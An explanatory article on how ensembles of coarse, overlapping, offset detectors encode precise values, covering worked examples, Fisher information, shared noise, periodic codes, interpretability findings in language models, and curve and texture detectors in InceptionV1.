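# How neural networks get precise values from many coarse, offset detectors

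## What is an ensemble of coarse, offset detectors?

An ensemble of coarse, offset detectors is a group of parts in a brain or an artificial neural network that together represent a quantity, such as a position, an angle or a count, more precisely than any one of them does. Each part responds to a broad range of values, and the ranges overlap but are offset from one another. The colour-sensitive cells of the human eye work this way, as do the neurons that crickets use to sense wind direction. Researchers have found similar groups in artificial networks that classify images and in language models.

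### Three detectors on a line

Suppose a quantity can take any value from 0 to 30, and three detectors respond to it. Detector A is active between 0 and 18, detector B between 6 and 24, and detector C between 12 and 30. Knowing that one detector is active narrows the value only to a range 18 units wide, but knowing exactly which detectors are active narrows it to one of five ranges, each 6 units wide. If A alone is active, the value lies between 0 and 6. A and B together mean 6 to 12, all three mean 12 to 18, B and C mean 18 to 24, and C alone means 24 to 30.

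In *Distributed Representations*, an early and full argument for such codes, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) explain the gain in precision by counting the edges of the detectors' ranges. The pattern of activity changes whenever the value crosses an edge, so each edge separates two groups of values. A broad range makes a single active unit less informative, they write, but "the combination of active units is far more specific". Hinton points out in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that broad ranges reduce the number of detectors needed for a given precision only when the quantity has two or more dimensions.

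Real detectors rarely switch cleanly on and off. So let each one give its largest output, 9, at the centre of its range (9 for A, 15 for B, 21 for C), and let the output fall by 1 for every unit of distance from the centre until it reaches 0 at the edge. A few values then produce these outputs:

| Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 17 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 21 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
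| 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the true value is 13. A outputs 5, which fits a true value of 5 or 13, because both are the same distance from A's centre. B outputs 7, which fits 13 or 17, so only 13 fits both outputs. If each output may be off by 1 in either direction, A narrows the value to 4–6 or 12–14, and B narrows it to 12–14 or 16–18. Together they narrow it to 12–14, a range 2 units wide, compared with 6 for the on/off version.

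A *detector* is any part of a network whose output rises when a quantity lies in some range. Its *tuning curve* is its average response plotted against the value of the quantity. The curve is a triangle in this example but more often a smooth bump in practice. The response is averaged because it can vary from occasion to occasion even when the value is the same. The *offset* between two detectors is the difference between the values at which they respond most, which is 6 for A and B. A *population code* represents a value by the joint activity of many detectors, and *coarse coding* is a population code built from broad, overlapping detectors. The *readout* is the later part of the system that turns this joint activity into an estimate or a decision. In the example, a simple readout would compare the three outputs with the row for each possible value and return the value whose row is closest.

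Colour vision poses a harder version of the problem. The three types of human cone cell absorb light best at about 560, 530 and 425 nanometres, according to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, and each cell has only one output. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates the consequence with three lights. Two have wavelengths on either side of a receptor's peak, each at a point where the receptor is half as sensitive as at the peak. The third is at the peak wavelength but has half the power of the others. All three excite the receptor equally, so its output alone cannot distinguish a change of colour from a change of brightness.

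The same problem would arise on the line if an unknown strength multiplied every output. A's 5 could then come from a full-strength signal at 13 or a weaker one at 9, but the ratio of A to B is 5 to 7 only at 13, whatever the strength. In *Human Wavelength Discrimination of Monochromatic Light Explained by Optimal Wavelength Decoding*, Zhaoping, Geisler and May (2011) worked out the best possible readout for the cones, which finds the light most likely to have caused the photon absorptions in the three types, and compared its errors with the smallest wavelength differences that people can see. At long wavelengths, the readout predicted much finer discrimination than people achieve if it took the brightness as known. Its predictions agreed well with the human data when it had to estimate wavelength and brightness together. How precisely an ensemble can measure one quantity therefore depends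 partly on what else the readout must estimate from the same outputs.

### Copies, spares and offset detectors

Several parts can respond to one quantity without forming an ensemble of this kind. Suppose the three detectors were all copies of A, each with independent noise. Averaging *n* copies divides the typical error by the square root of *n*, so a hundred copies would give a reading ten times steadier than one. But the reading would fit 5 and 13 equally well however many copies there were.

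Copies do occur in artificial networks. An artificial *neuron* adds up its inputs with learned weights and passes the sum through a simple function, and a *layer* is a set of neurons that compute at the same stage. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, 2021) took trained image classifiers, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, silenced the others and measured the error without retraining. In a network with 512 neurons in that layer, trained on a standard collection of small photographs, about 100 were enough to classify almost every training image correctly. Beyond that number, the error on new images fell towards its floor roughly as one over the square root of the number kept, which is the rate at which error falls when independent measurements are averaged.

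These networks contain copies of whole groups of neurons. One subset of about a hundred neurons carries nearly all the information in the layer, and another subset carries the same information with different noise. The neurons within a subset can differ a good deal from one another. Doimo and colleagues found these copies only in networks that had been trained with a penalty on large weights and until they made no errors on their training data.

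A spare, by contrast, contributes little while another part works and takes over when that part fails. If the example also had a detector with the same range as A that stayed silent as long as A was active, that detector would affect the estimate only after A failed.

Offset detectors are useful together because each separates values that another confuses. B separates 5 from 13, and A separates 13 from 17. If one is lost, some of those distinctions are lost too, and the remaining detectors don't necessarily compensate. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* describes an example in the cricket's cercal system, where a small group of neurons respond to wind, each with its own preferred direction. When experimenters killed one of these neurons, the others did not change their firing rates.

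Real ensembles can mix all of these arrangements. For judging the colour of a uniform patch of light, Zhaoping and colleagues treat all the cones of one type as "a single giant cone", because their summed output contains all the information that the separate cells could provide. The eye therefore has many copies within each type and offsets between types. *Degeneracy* describes a related distinction in biology between redundancy, in which identical parts have identical functions, and degeneracy, in which parts have partially overlapping functions. Offset detectors are degenerate in this sense. They can partly cover for one another where their ranges overlap, so an experimenter who removes one and sees little change may mistake its neighbours for redundant copies.

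### The example inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. An *attention head* is part of a layer that copies a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the end, the network computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. The *logit margin* is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

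A, B and C could each be a neuron, an attention head or a *feature* in such a network. A feature is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input) that stands for something recognisable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If a layer's activations reach far along the furriness direction, the network represents the input as strongly furry at that layer. Researchers usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate tool that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

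The same ensemble also has a geometric description, in which the three outputs in each row of the table are the coordinates of a point in space. As the value rises from 0 to 30, the point leaves the origin, passes through (9, 3, 0), (3, 9, 3) and (0, 3, 9), and returns to the origin, so 0 and 30 are the only two values that share a point. This path is a *representation manifold*, the curve or surface that activations trace as a quantity varies. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), the quantity is a place in the night sky, and the activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere. The detector and manifold descriptions are compatible. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text both as ten features with staggered, overlapping tuning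 curves and as one continuous curve.

Experimenters learn what a part of a network does by interfering with it and seeing what changes. *Ablation* removes the part's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with one taken from another input. Both are easy to do by hand on the three detectors, and the results show why such experiments should be interpreted with caution.

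### What a test of one part can miss

How much each detector matters depends on the value being represented. At 13, the outputs are 5, 7 and 1, and the readout returns the value with the closest row (the smallest sum of squared differences). Setting C to zero moves the estimate from 13 to about 12.7, setting A to zero moves it to 16, and setting B to zero moves it to 5, the value that A alone could not separate from 13. From these results, an experimenter would rank B first and might dismiss C as irrelevant. At 17, though, setting C to zero shifts the estimate by 3 units, while setting A to zero shifts it by a third of a unit.

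Editing a single detector causes a similar problem. Suppose the value is 21, so the outputs are 0, 3 and 9, and we patch in A's output from a run at 13. The outputs become 5, 3 and 9, a combination that no value on the line produces. The closest row is still the one for 21, so the estimate doesn't change, but the ensemble is now in a state it would never otherwise reach. Patching all three detectors moves the estimate to 13. In language models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that shifting activations along the curve for a quantity such as temperature changes the output smoothly and predictably. Steering activations off the curve can destroy a model's fluency, according to a result by Wurgaft and colleagues cited in *How to track your tangent space* (2026).

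In a large network, the remaining parts may also respond to the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When the model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help write the name Mary to the output. Ablating all three changes the logit margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three along with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Testing one head at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both groups. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single parts in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

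Whether such heads are spares is in dispute. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened a part's signal instead of deleting it. A spare should stay flat as the signal weakens, then jump when it switches on. Across four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream parts they examined instead changed almost linearly with the weakening, and 52 of those 68 had a slope opposing the weakened part. On this account, downstream parts were already opposing the part, and removing it ends that opposition. The same held for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task, so at least some of the apparent backups there were probably never idle. Either way, an ablation measures the missing part's effect together with the reaction of everything downstream.

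Text wrapping works much like the worked example. Gurnee and colleagues studied an attention head that gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain in a line and when 17 remain, much as A does at 5 and 13. Other heads with different offsets distinguish these two cases. Someone who examined the first head alone could conclude that the model has only a vague estimate of the space left, but the sum of the heads' outputs gives a precise one.

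## How precise can overlapping detectors be, and what limits them?

Three overlapping detectors on a line separate five ranges of values, compared with only three if they were placed side by side. How much more precise they can be depends on their width, the number of dimensions of the quantity, and the noise in their outputs.

### Counting edges

Hinton and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of on-off detectors by counting the edges of their *fields*, the regions of values that switch them on. They define accuracy as the number of different activity patterns that appear as a point moves a standard distance through the space of possible values. On a line, each field has two edges however wide it is, so *n* overlapping fields can produce at most 2*n* − 1 patterns with at least one detector active, compared with *n* for fields placed side by side. Once fields on a line overlap, widening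 them further does not increase accuracy.

In a plane, wider fields do improve precision. A straight path crosses every field whose centre lies within one radius of it, so larger fields mean more crossings. If 100 circular fields with a radius of 10 units are scattered at random over a square with sides of 100 units, a straight path from one side to the opposite side crosses about 20 of them. It enters and leaves each one, so the pattern of active detectors changes about 40 times, or about once every 2.5 units. With a radius of 20 units, it changes about every 1.25 units. If the same 100 detectors instead divided the square into separate square cells, the pattern would change only every 10 units, the width of a cell.

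For *n* fields of radius *r* in *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*ᵏ⁻¹. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an edge in a three-dimensional scene, which takes six numbers to describe. With *k* = 6, doubling the radius of the fields makes the code 32 times as accurate.

Another way to cover the square with few detectors is to use 50 for columns and 50 for rows, each 2 units wide. This works for one point but fails for two, because two active columns and two active rows have four intersections, and the pattern doesn't show which two contain the points. Circular fields avoid this particular problem because each one responds to a combination of horizontal and vertical position.

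Overlapping detectors still work poorly when several points are close together. Hinton distinguishes the *accuracy* of a code, meaning how far a point must move before the representation changes, from its *resolution*, meaning how close two points can be and still be told apart. With fields of radius 20, a lone point has to move only about 1.25 units to change the pattern. But two points 5 units apart activate mostly the same detectors, and the combined pattern may fit a single point or many other pairs. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest a field diameter about equal to the spacing between points that are present at the same time. Coarse coding therefore works better for a quantity that has one value at a time, such as the length of the current line of text, than for a scene with many nearby points.

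Whether coarse coding works also depends on how the network uses the value. If a readout adds up the effects of the active detectors, neighbouring values will have similar effects, because they activate mostly the same detectors. That's fine for steering, where a one-degree change in bearing should change the command only slightly, but it would be useless for looking up who lives at each house number in a street. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding is useful only when the effect required of a value is roughly the average of those required of its neighbours.

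### Graded outputs and noise

Hinton and colleagues kept outputs coarse in their analysis because a single detector with unlimited output precision could carry an unlimited amount of information. Asking how precise graded detectors can be therefore makes sense only if there is some noise.

Suppose a detector's output is its tuning curve *f*(*s*) plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If the curve has slope *f*′(*s*) at the true value, shifting the value by one unit shifts the average output by *f*′(*s*). An output error of σ therefore corresponds to an error of σ/|*f*′(*s*)| in the value. The inverse square of that error, *f*′(*s*)²/σ², measures the detector's precision. If the detectors' noise is independent and normally distributed, their precisions add up to the *Fisher information*:

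*I*(*s*) = Σ *f*ᵢ′(*s*)² / σ²

*Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) describes Fisher information, *I*, as a measure of how different the recorded activities are likely to be for two slightly different stimuli. No readout that is right on average can have a standard error below 1/√*I*, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound.

The formula includes the slope of the tuning curve but not its height. At the peak of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so a small change in the value barely changes the detector's output, and the detector contributes least to fine distinctions there.

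Consider a row of detectors centred 10 units apart, each with a Gaussian tuning curve, *f*(*s*) = exp(−(*s* − *c*)²/2*w*²), where *c* is the detector's centre. The peak output is 1, the width *w* is 10 and the noise is 0.1. Each detector gives more than half its peak output over a span of about 24 units. When the true value is 50, the detectors contribute as follows:

| Detector centre | Average output | Size of slope | Contribution to *I* |
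|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 and 60 | 0.61 | 0.061 | 0.37 each |
| 30 and 70 | 0.14 | 0.027 | 0.07 each |
| 20 and 80 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 each |

The detectors at 40 and 60 supply more than four fifths of the total, which is 0.88. The total hardly changes for other values, because as the value moves off one detector's slope it moves onto another's. Replacing the sum with an integral gives a simple approximation for detectors with centres a distance *d* apart:

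*I* ≈ √π / (2*wd*σ²) = 0.89

The best possible standard error is therefore about 1.06 units, even though each detector responds over a range of more than 20 units. Placing twice as many detectors in the same range would reduce the error to 0.75 units, and halving the noise instead would reduce it to 0.53.

Fisher information measures only how well a code separates values that are close together. Detector A from the earlier example cannot distinguish 5 from 13, but its Fisher information doesn't show this. The detector is equally steep at both values, so its Fisher information is the same at both.

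### Width and dimensions

Since *w* is in the denominator of the approximation, narrower detectors are more precise on a line, until they are so narrow that gaps open between their slopes. At a spacing of 10, a width of about 7 gives the best worst-case precision, with a standard error that never exceeds about 0.96. At a width of 3, the detectors provide almost no information about small changes around their own centres, because the active detector is at its flat peak and its neighbours are inactive. Making detectors too wide reduces precision less than making them too narrow. The standard error is 1.06 at a width of 10 and 1.84 at a width of 30.

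Doubling the detectors' width in *k* dimensions makes 2ᵏ times as many of them respond to any given value, but it also halves their slopes, which cuts each one's contribution to the Fisher information to a quarter. The Fisher information for each dimension therefore changes by a factor of 2ᵏ⁻², so it halves in one dimension, stays the same in two and doubles in three. Zhang and Sejnowski published this scaling rule in 1999.

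Widening the detectors helps less under the rule than under Hinton's formula. In six dimensions, doubling the width makes the smallest possible error 4 times smaller for graded detectors, whereas the on/off code becomes 32 times as accurate. This is because the edge of an on/off field stays just as sharp when the field is wider, but a graded bump with a fixed height has to flatten as it spreads.

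How quickly precision improves with the number of detectors also depends on whether their width changes. Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2022), in *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons*, note that with independent noise the error typically falls as 1/√*N* for *N* neurons, but in some models it falls as 1/*N* if the width is adjusted as well. The worked example shows both rates. Covering the same range with four times as many detectors lowers the bound from 1.06 to 0.53 if they keep their width of 10, and to 0.27 if they shrink to a width of 2.5 to match their new spacing.

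All of these results assume that noise is independent and equally strong at every width. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, concluded that there is no general answer to whether narrow or wide tuning curves are better, because it depends critically on how noise is correlated across neurons.

### Turning outputs into an estimate

The Cramér–Rao bound describes the best precision a readout could achieve, and a simple readout can fall well short of it. One simple readout returns the centre of the most active detector. In the worked example, this can only produce multiples of 10, so the typical error across all values is 2.9 units even with no noise.

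The *population vector* uses every detector. To estimate a direction, it adds arrows that point in each detector's preferred direction, with lengths proportional to the detectors' outputs, and takes the direction of the sum. On a line, the equivalent is an average of the detectors' centres weighted by their outputs. Using more detectors doesn't guarantee a better result. With eleven detectors centred from 0 to 100 and a true value of 50, the weighted average has a standard error of about 4.2 units, four times the bound. Three quarters of the variance comes from the four detectors 40 or 50 units away, which carry almost no signal at 50 but whose noise the average multiplies by their distance from 50.

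*Maximum likelihood* avoids this by accounting for the noise. It compares the observed outputs with the pattern expected for each possible value and returns the value that makes the observed outputs most probable. When the noise is independent, normally distributed and equally strong in every detector, this is the closest-row rule from the three-detector example. In the worked example, its error is about 1.1, close to the bound. A *Bayesian* readout also accounts for how likely each value was before the outputs were observed.

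The population vector's accuracy depends on the kind of noise. Pouget and colleagues simulated the cricket's wind system with four neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and assumed that each neuron's noise variance equals its average output. A silent neuron then adds no noise, and the population vector estimates the wind direction to within a few degrees. Maximum likelihood is slightly more accurate on average, and the Bayesian readout is slightly more accurate than maximum likelihood. Both methods typically have a larger advantage over the population vector when there are many evenly spaced neurons.

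The cricket model also has an exception to the rule about peaks. When the wind blows in exactly one neuron's preferred direction, only that neuron fires and the other three are reliably silent, so every readout compared gives the correct direction each time.

Often a network only needs to decide whether the value is above or below some threshold, not estimate it. For small differences, Pouget and colleagues weight each detector's output by its slope divided by its noise variance and add up the results. At a threshold of 50 in the worked example, the detector at 50 gets a weight of zero, those above it get positive weights and those below it get negative ones, so the readout mainly compares the detectors at 60 and 40. Pouget and colleagues cite evidence that people and animals rely on neurons in this pattern when making fine discriminations. An artificial neuron can do the same calculation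 in one step because it computes a weighted sum.

### Noise that the detectors share

Adding detectors always improves precision if their noise is independent, and sometimes even if it is shared. Suppose a disturbance raises the outputs of the detectors at 40 and 60 by the same amount. A readout that subtracts one output from the other cancels the disturbance. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews recordings from the retina and cortex in which particular patterns of shared noise improve the code. Even a detector that doesn't respond to the quantity can help if it picks up the same disturbance as one that does, because the readout can then subtract the disturbance.

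The harmful kind of shared noise looks exactly like a change in the value. Suppose the true value is 50, but an error earlier in the system makes every detector respond as it would to 51. The outputs form a perfectly normal pattern for 51, and no readout could discover the mistake from the detectors alone. Neuroscientists call noise of this kind *differential correlations*. If *I*₀ is the Fisher information without it and ε is the variance of the shared error, the information that remains is

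*I* = *I*₀ / (1 + ε*I*₀)

or, in terms of variances, 1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ + ε. Adding detectors shrinks the first term on the right but leaves the second alone, so the information can never exceed 1/ε. In the worked example, a shared error of half a unit raises the best standard error from 1.06 to 1.17, which is hardly noticeable. With a hundred times as many detectors, the standard error would be 0.11 without the shared error and 0.51 with it.

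Noise shared across detectors can come from a bottleneck earlier in the system. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal. Likewise, if every detector in a layer of an artificial network depends on one upstream estimate, an error in that estimate shifts them all together, and adding detectors to the layer won't correct it.

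Researchers still dispute whether real brains come near such a limit. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded about 330 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice watching striped patterns drift in eight directions. Each additional neuron added less information on average than the one before. The researchers then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise but leaves the tuning curves intact. In the shuffled data, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. By fitting the theory of differential correlations to the original data, they predicted that tens of thousands of the area's hundreds of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information about direction.

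Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion about the limit. They analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, which viewed stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. The strongest noise overlapped with the signal, but not closely enough to cap the information. In one mouse, their fit implies that each quadrupling of the number of neurons would roughly double the information, without limit. They also showed that a good fit to the capped formula proves little, because *I*₀ could be any quantity that keeps growing and ε is unknown. An extrapolation like the one by Kafashan and colleagues is open to this objection. Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, by assuming that patterns in the noise continue in larger populations.

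A newer method is meant to measure the shared error without extrapolating. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, divide the recorded neurons into two halves, estimate the value from each half separately, and check whether the errors in the two estimates are correlated. An error that affects all the neurons should appear in both halves. One peer reviewer objected that other kinds of shared noise could also make the halves agree when there are too few neurons to average that noise out. Another noted that an estimate of 0.26 degrees in one dataset appeared to rise to about 0.6 when the analysis used fewer trials. The cap on precision is well understood in theory, but its size in any particular brain area is not settled.

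### Periodic detectors

The detectors described so far each have a single peak, but *grid cells*, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, respond at many regularly spaced places in an animal's surroundings. A single grid cell leaves the animal's position highly ambiguous, but groups of grid cells with different spacings can together determine the position. Networks that do arithmetic also contain periodic detectors.

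A group of 9 detectors can identify a whole number's position within a repeating cycle of 9. Groups of 10 and 11 detectors can do the same for cycles of 10 and 11. Each number from 0 to 989 has a unique combination of these three positions, so the 30 detectors can distinguish 990 values. A fourth group of 13 detectors, for a cycle of 13, raises that to 12,870, because each new group multiplies the number of distinguishable values. Over a fixed range, precision can therefore improve exponentially with the number of neurons, a result that Blanco Malerba and colleagues credit to Sreenivasan and Fiete, Mathis and colleagues, and others.

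A small mistake in one group can cause a large error in the estimate. The number 500 is at position 5 in the cycle of 9, position 0 in the cycle of 10 and position 5 in the cycle of 11. If noise changes the first position from 5 to 6, the three positions match 60 instead. Using less of the available range makes the code safer. If only the numbers from 0 to 89 can occur, any mistake in just one group produces a combination that matches no permitted number, so a readout can detect it.

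Blanco Malerba and colleagues explain the trade-off by the shape of the representation manifold. Neurons that each have one broad peak produce a short, smooth curve, while periodic neurons produce a much longer one folded into the same limited space. Noise of a given size covers a smaller fraction of the longer curve, so nearby values are easier to separate. But the folds bring distant values close together, and noise can push the activity from one fold to another. Fisher information increases with the length of the curve and doesn't account for the folds, so it would be high for such a code no matter how often the code produced enormous errors.

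They also found that exponential precision doesn't require the regular spacing of grid cells. In their model, a large layer of neurons with ordinary bell-shaped tuning curves feeds a much smaller layer through random connections, which gives the second layer irregular tuning curves with many peaks. If the first layer's tuning curves are extremely narrow, even neighbouring values produce unrelated patterns in the second layer, so a wrong estimate can fall anywhere in the range. Wider tuning curves make the second layer's responses smoother, so most errors are small, but curves that are too wide reduce fine precision. At the best width, the error falls exponentially with the number of neurons in the second layer.

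### Why use broad detectors on a line?

A character count has one dimension, and for one dimension with independent noise, the theory favours narrow detectors. The detectors may still look broad, partly because there may be few of them. Ten detectors covering 100 values must be about 10 units apart, and each must be at least several units wide to avoid gaps between their slopes. They will therefore look broad compared with a precision of one unit, even when they are about as narrow as is useful.

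That doesn't explain why some detectors are several times wider than their spacing, which reduces precision for values on a line. One reason to accept the loss, suggested by the model of Blanco Malerba and colleagues, is that broad tuning in one layer can prevent very large errors in the next. Shared noise could also change which width is best, and narrow detectors are less necessary when the readout should treat neighbouring values alike. The way attention heads compute their outputs may itself make narrow tuning difficult. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to look at particular networks and at what their later layers do with the value.

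## Which offset detectors have been found in vision networks?

The best-studied offset detectors in an artificial network are ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into a thousand categories, but a team at OpenAI found that these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries, each with its own preferred orientation.

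A curve's orientation can take any value from 0 to 360 degrees, because turning an arc by 180 degrees makes it bulge the opposite way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors *tile* this range, meaning that each detector responds to one stretch of it and together they cover all of it.

InceptionV1 is a *convolutional* network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each curve detector has a copy at every position. Each copy responds to the same arc in its own patch of the image. The location of the active copies indicates where a curve is, and the mix of active neurons at that location indicates which way it faces.

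### How broadly each neuron responds

The OpenAI team took photographs that strongly activated one of the neurons and rotated them. As a photograph turned, the neuron's output gradually fell, and the output of the neuron with the next preferred orientation rose. Plotted together, the responses form a row of roughly Gaussian bumps.

The team sampled photographs across one neuron's range of outputs to see how wide the bumps are. Curves close to its preferred orientation produced the largest outputs. Some curves about 45 degrees away brought it close to its firing threshold, and it was furthest below the threshold for photographs of curves more than 45 degrees away. The neuron therefore responds over roughly 90 degrees, a quarter of a circle. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart, so a typical curve should activate two or three of them.

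Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the team also drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and curvature separately. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's output to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. According to Olah and colleagues, the neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels but tolerate a wide range of radii. Tighter curves activate a neuron over a wider range of rotations because they contain more orientations, and a full circle contains every orientation.

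One neuron's output therefore depends on curvature as well as orientation, much as a cone's output depends on brightness as well as colour. Comparing neighbouring neurons can help separate curvature from orientation, as the ratio of A to B did in the three-detector example. The comparison is harder here because curvature changes the width of the tuning curves as well as their height.

InceptionV1 has no random noise when it classifies an image, since the same image always produces the same outputs. When orientation is read from its curve detectors, anything else that changes their outputs acts as noise. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on these detectors, but barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a neuron's output by several standard deviations. How much these shifts limit an estimate that combines several neurons depends on whether neighbouring neurons share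 them, as with shared noise in the brain.

### Are they really curve detectors?

The team tested the neuron they studied in detail by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the image to increase the neuron's output. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This suggests that the neuron is not a clock detector, although many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks.

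One researcher also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's outputs, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. Strong outputs came from clear curves. Weak outputs came from a more mixed set of images, and they matter because they are far more common. When images were weighted by the size of the neuron's output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity. The true share is probably higher, because many of the images sorted as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves the researcher had missed.

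A drawn corner activated the curve detectors less than a smooth arc did, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner off. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features.

### How the network builds them

The first layer of InceptionV1 contains simple edge detectors. The second layer combines them into edge detectors that depend less on an edge's exact position, and the third combines those into detectors of short lines and very small curves. The fourth layer has early curve detectors, which supply much of the input to the ten curve detectors in the fifth.

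Olah and colleagues examined the weights between these last two layers. Each early detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. When the two detectors are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along a longer one. When the early detector is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. When the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that better matches the early detector.

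The negative weights may also help the fifth layer distinguish a curve from one facing the opposite way. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from the ones they prefer. The ten neurons in the fifth layer don't, as we would expect if opposing detectors inhibit them.

The weights rotate with each curve detector's preferred orientation, so the circuit for one detector is approximately a rotated copy of the circuit for another. This property, called *equivariance*, made a circuit of about 50,000 weights simple enough to rebuild by hand.

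### The hand-written replacement

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, using the algorithm they had found in the learned network. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they handled colour and texture less well.

The comparison is good evidence that the researchers understood how the network computes these tuning curves, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with them. A stronger test is to replace the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and see whether the network still classifies images correctly. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, Neel Nanda writes that the replacement "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no percentage, and he lists as an open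 problem how much performance a hand-written version can recover, particularly if it also handles colour.

Even a high figure would need to be compared with the result of ablating the ten neurons. If silencing them barely lowered the network's accuracy, almost any replacement would appear to succeed. If a replacement recovered a large loss in accuracy, that would show that the network uses information about curves, but not how precisely it uses their orientation, because replacement neurons with roughly the right preferences might be enough.

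### Orientations that no single neuron covers

The ten neurons are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. This is partly because the same layer contains *double curve* detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, and some of these orientations fall in the gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing orientations. For the fifth layer, it used only the branch of the network that contains most of the curve detectors, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many features as its input had dimensions. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons when tested on the same kind of drawn curves, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons' orientations.

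A sparse autoencoder receives only the activations of the neurons it analyses, so curves in the gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations must already produce a recognisable pattern across those neurons, even though no single neuron specialises in them. Counting only individual curve neurons would underestimate how much of the full circle of orientations the layer covers. The exact number and spacing of the added detectors are less certain, because the autoencoder may itself divide a continuous range into separate features.

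Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons. The autoencoder expressed it mainly as three features. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger pressure to use few features. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, as expected if the neuron combines two separate curve detectors. Gorton called the work a very early report and presented these results as examples, not as a systematic survey of the layer.

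### A second family, for changes in texture

The fourth layer of InceptionV1 contains another family of detectors whose orientations cover the full circle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth. This often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head against out-of-focus leaves.

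The researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, then varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the patterns' frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles. Fifteen evenly spaced detectors would be 24 degrees apart, closer than the ten curve detectors.

These detectors get their offsets more simply. All fifteen draw mainly on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth areas, regardless of the texture's orientation. A detector's preferred angle depends on the positions of its weights from each group. For example, a detector with positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left and from the smooth group on the right detects a change from fine to smooth across a vertical boundary. Rotating this arrangement of weights produces the rest of the family.

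Similar families appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The preferred angles vary between networks, but each family covers the full circle, so the particular offsets seem to matter less than complete coverage.

### What do later layers do with the orientation?

Later layers could combine offset detectors to estimate orientation more precisely than any one detector can. They could also use each detector as a rough category, such as "curves upwards", without closely comparing neighbouring outputs. Both uses need detectors that cover the full circle, so the tuning curves alone don't show which one occurs.

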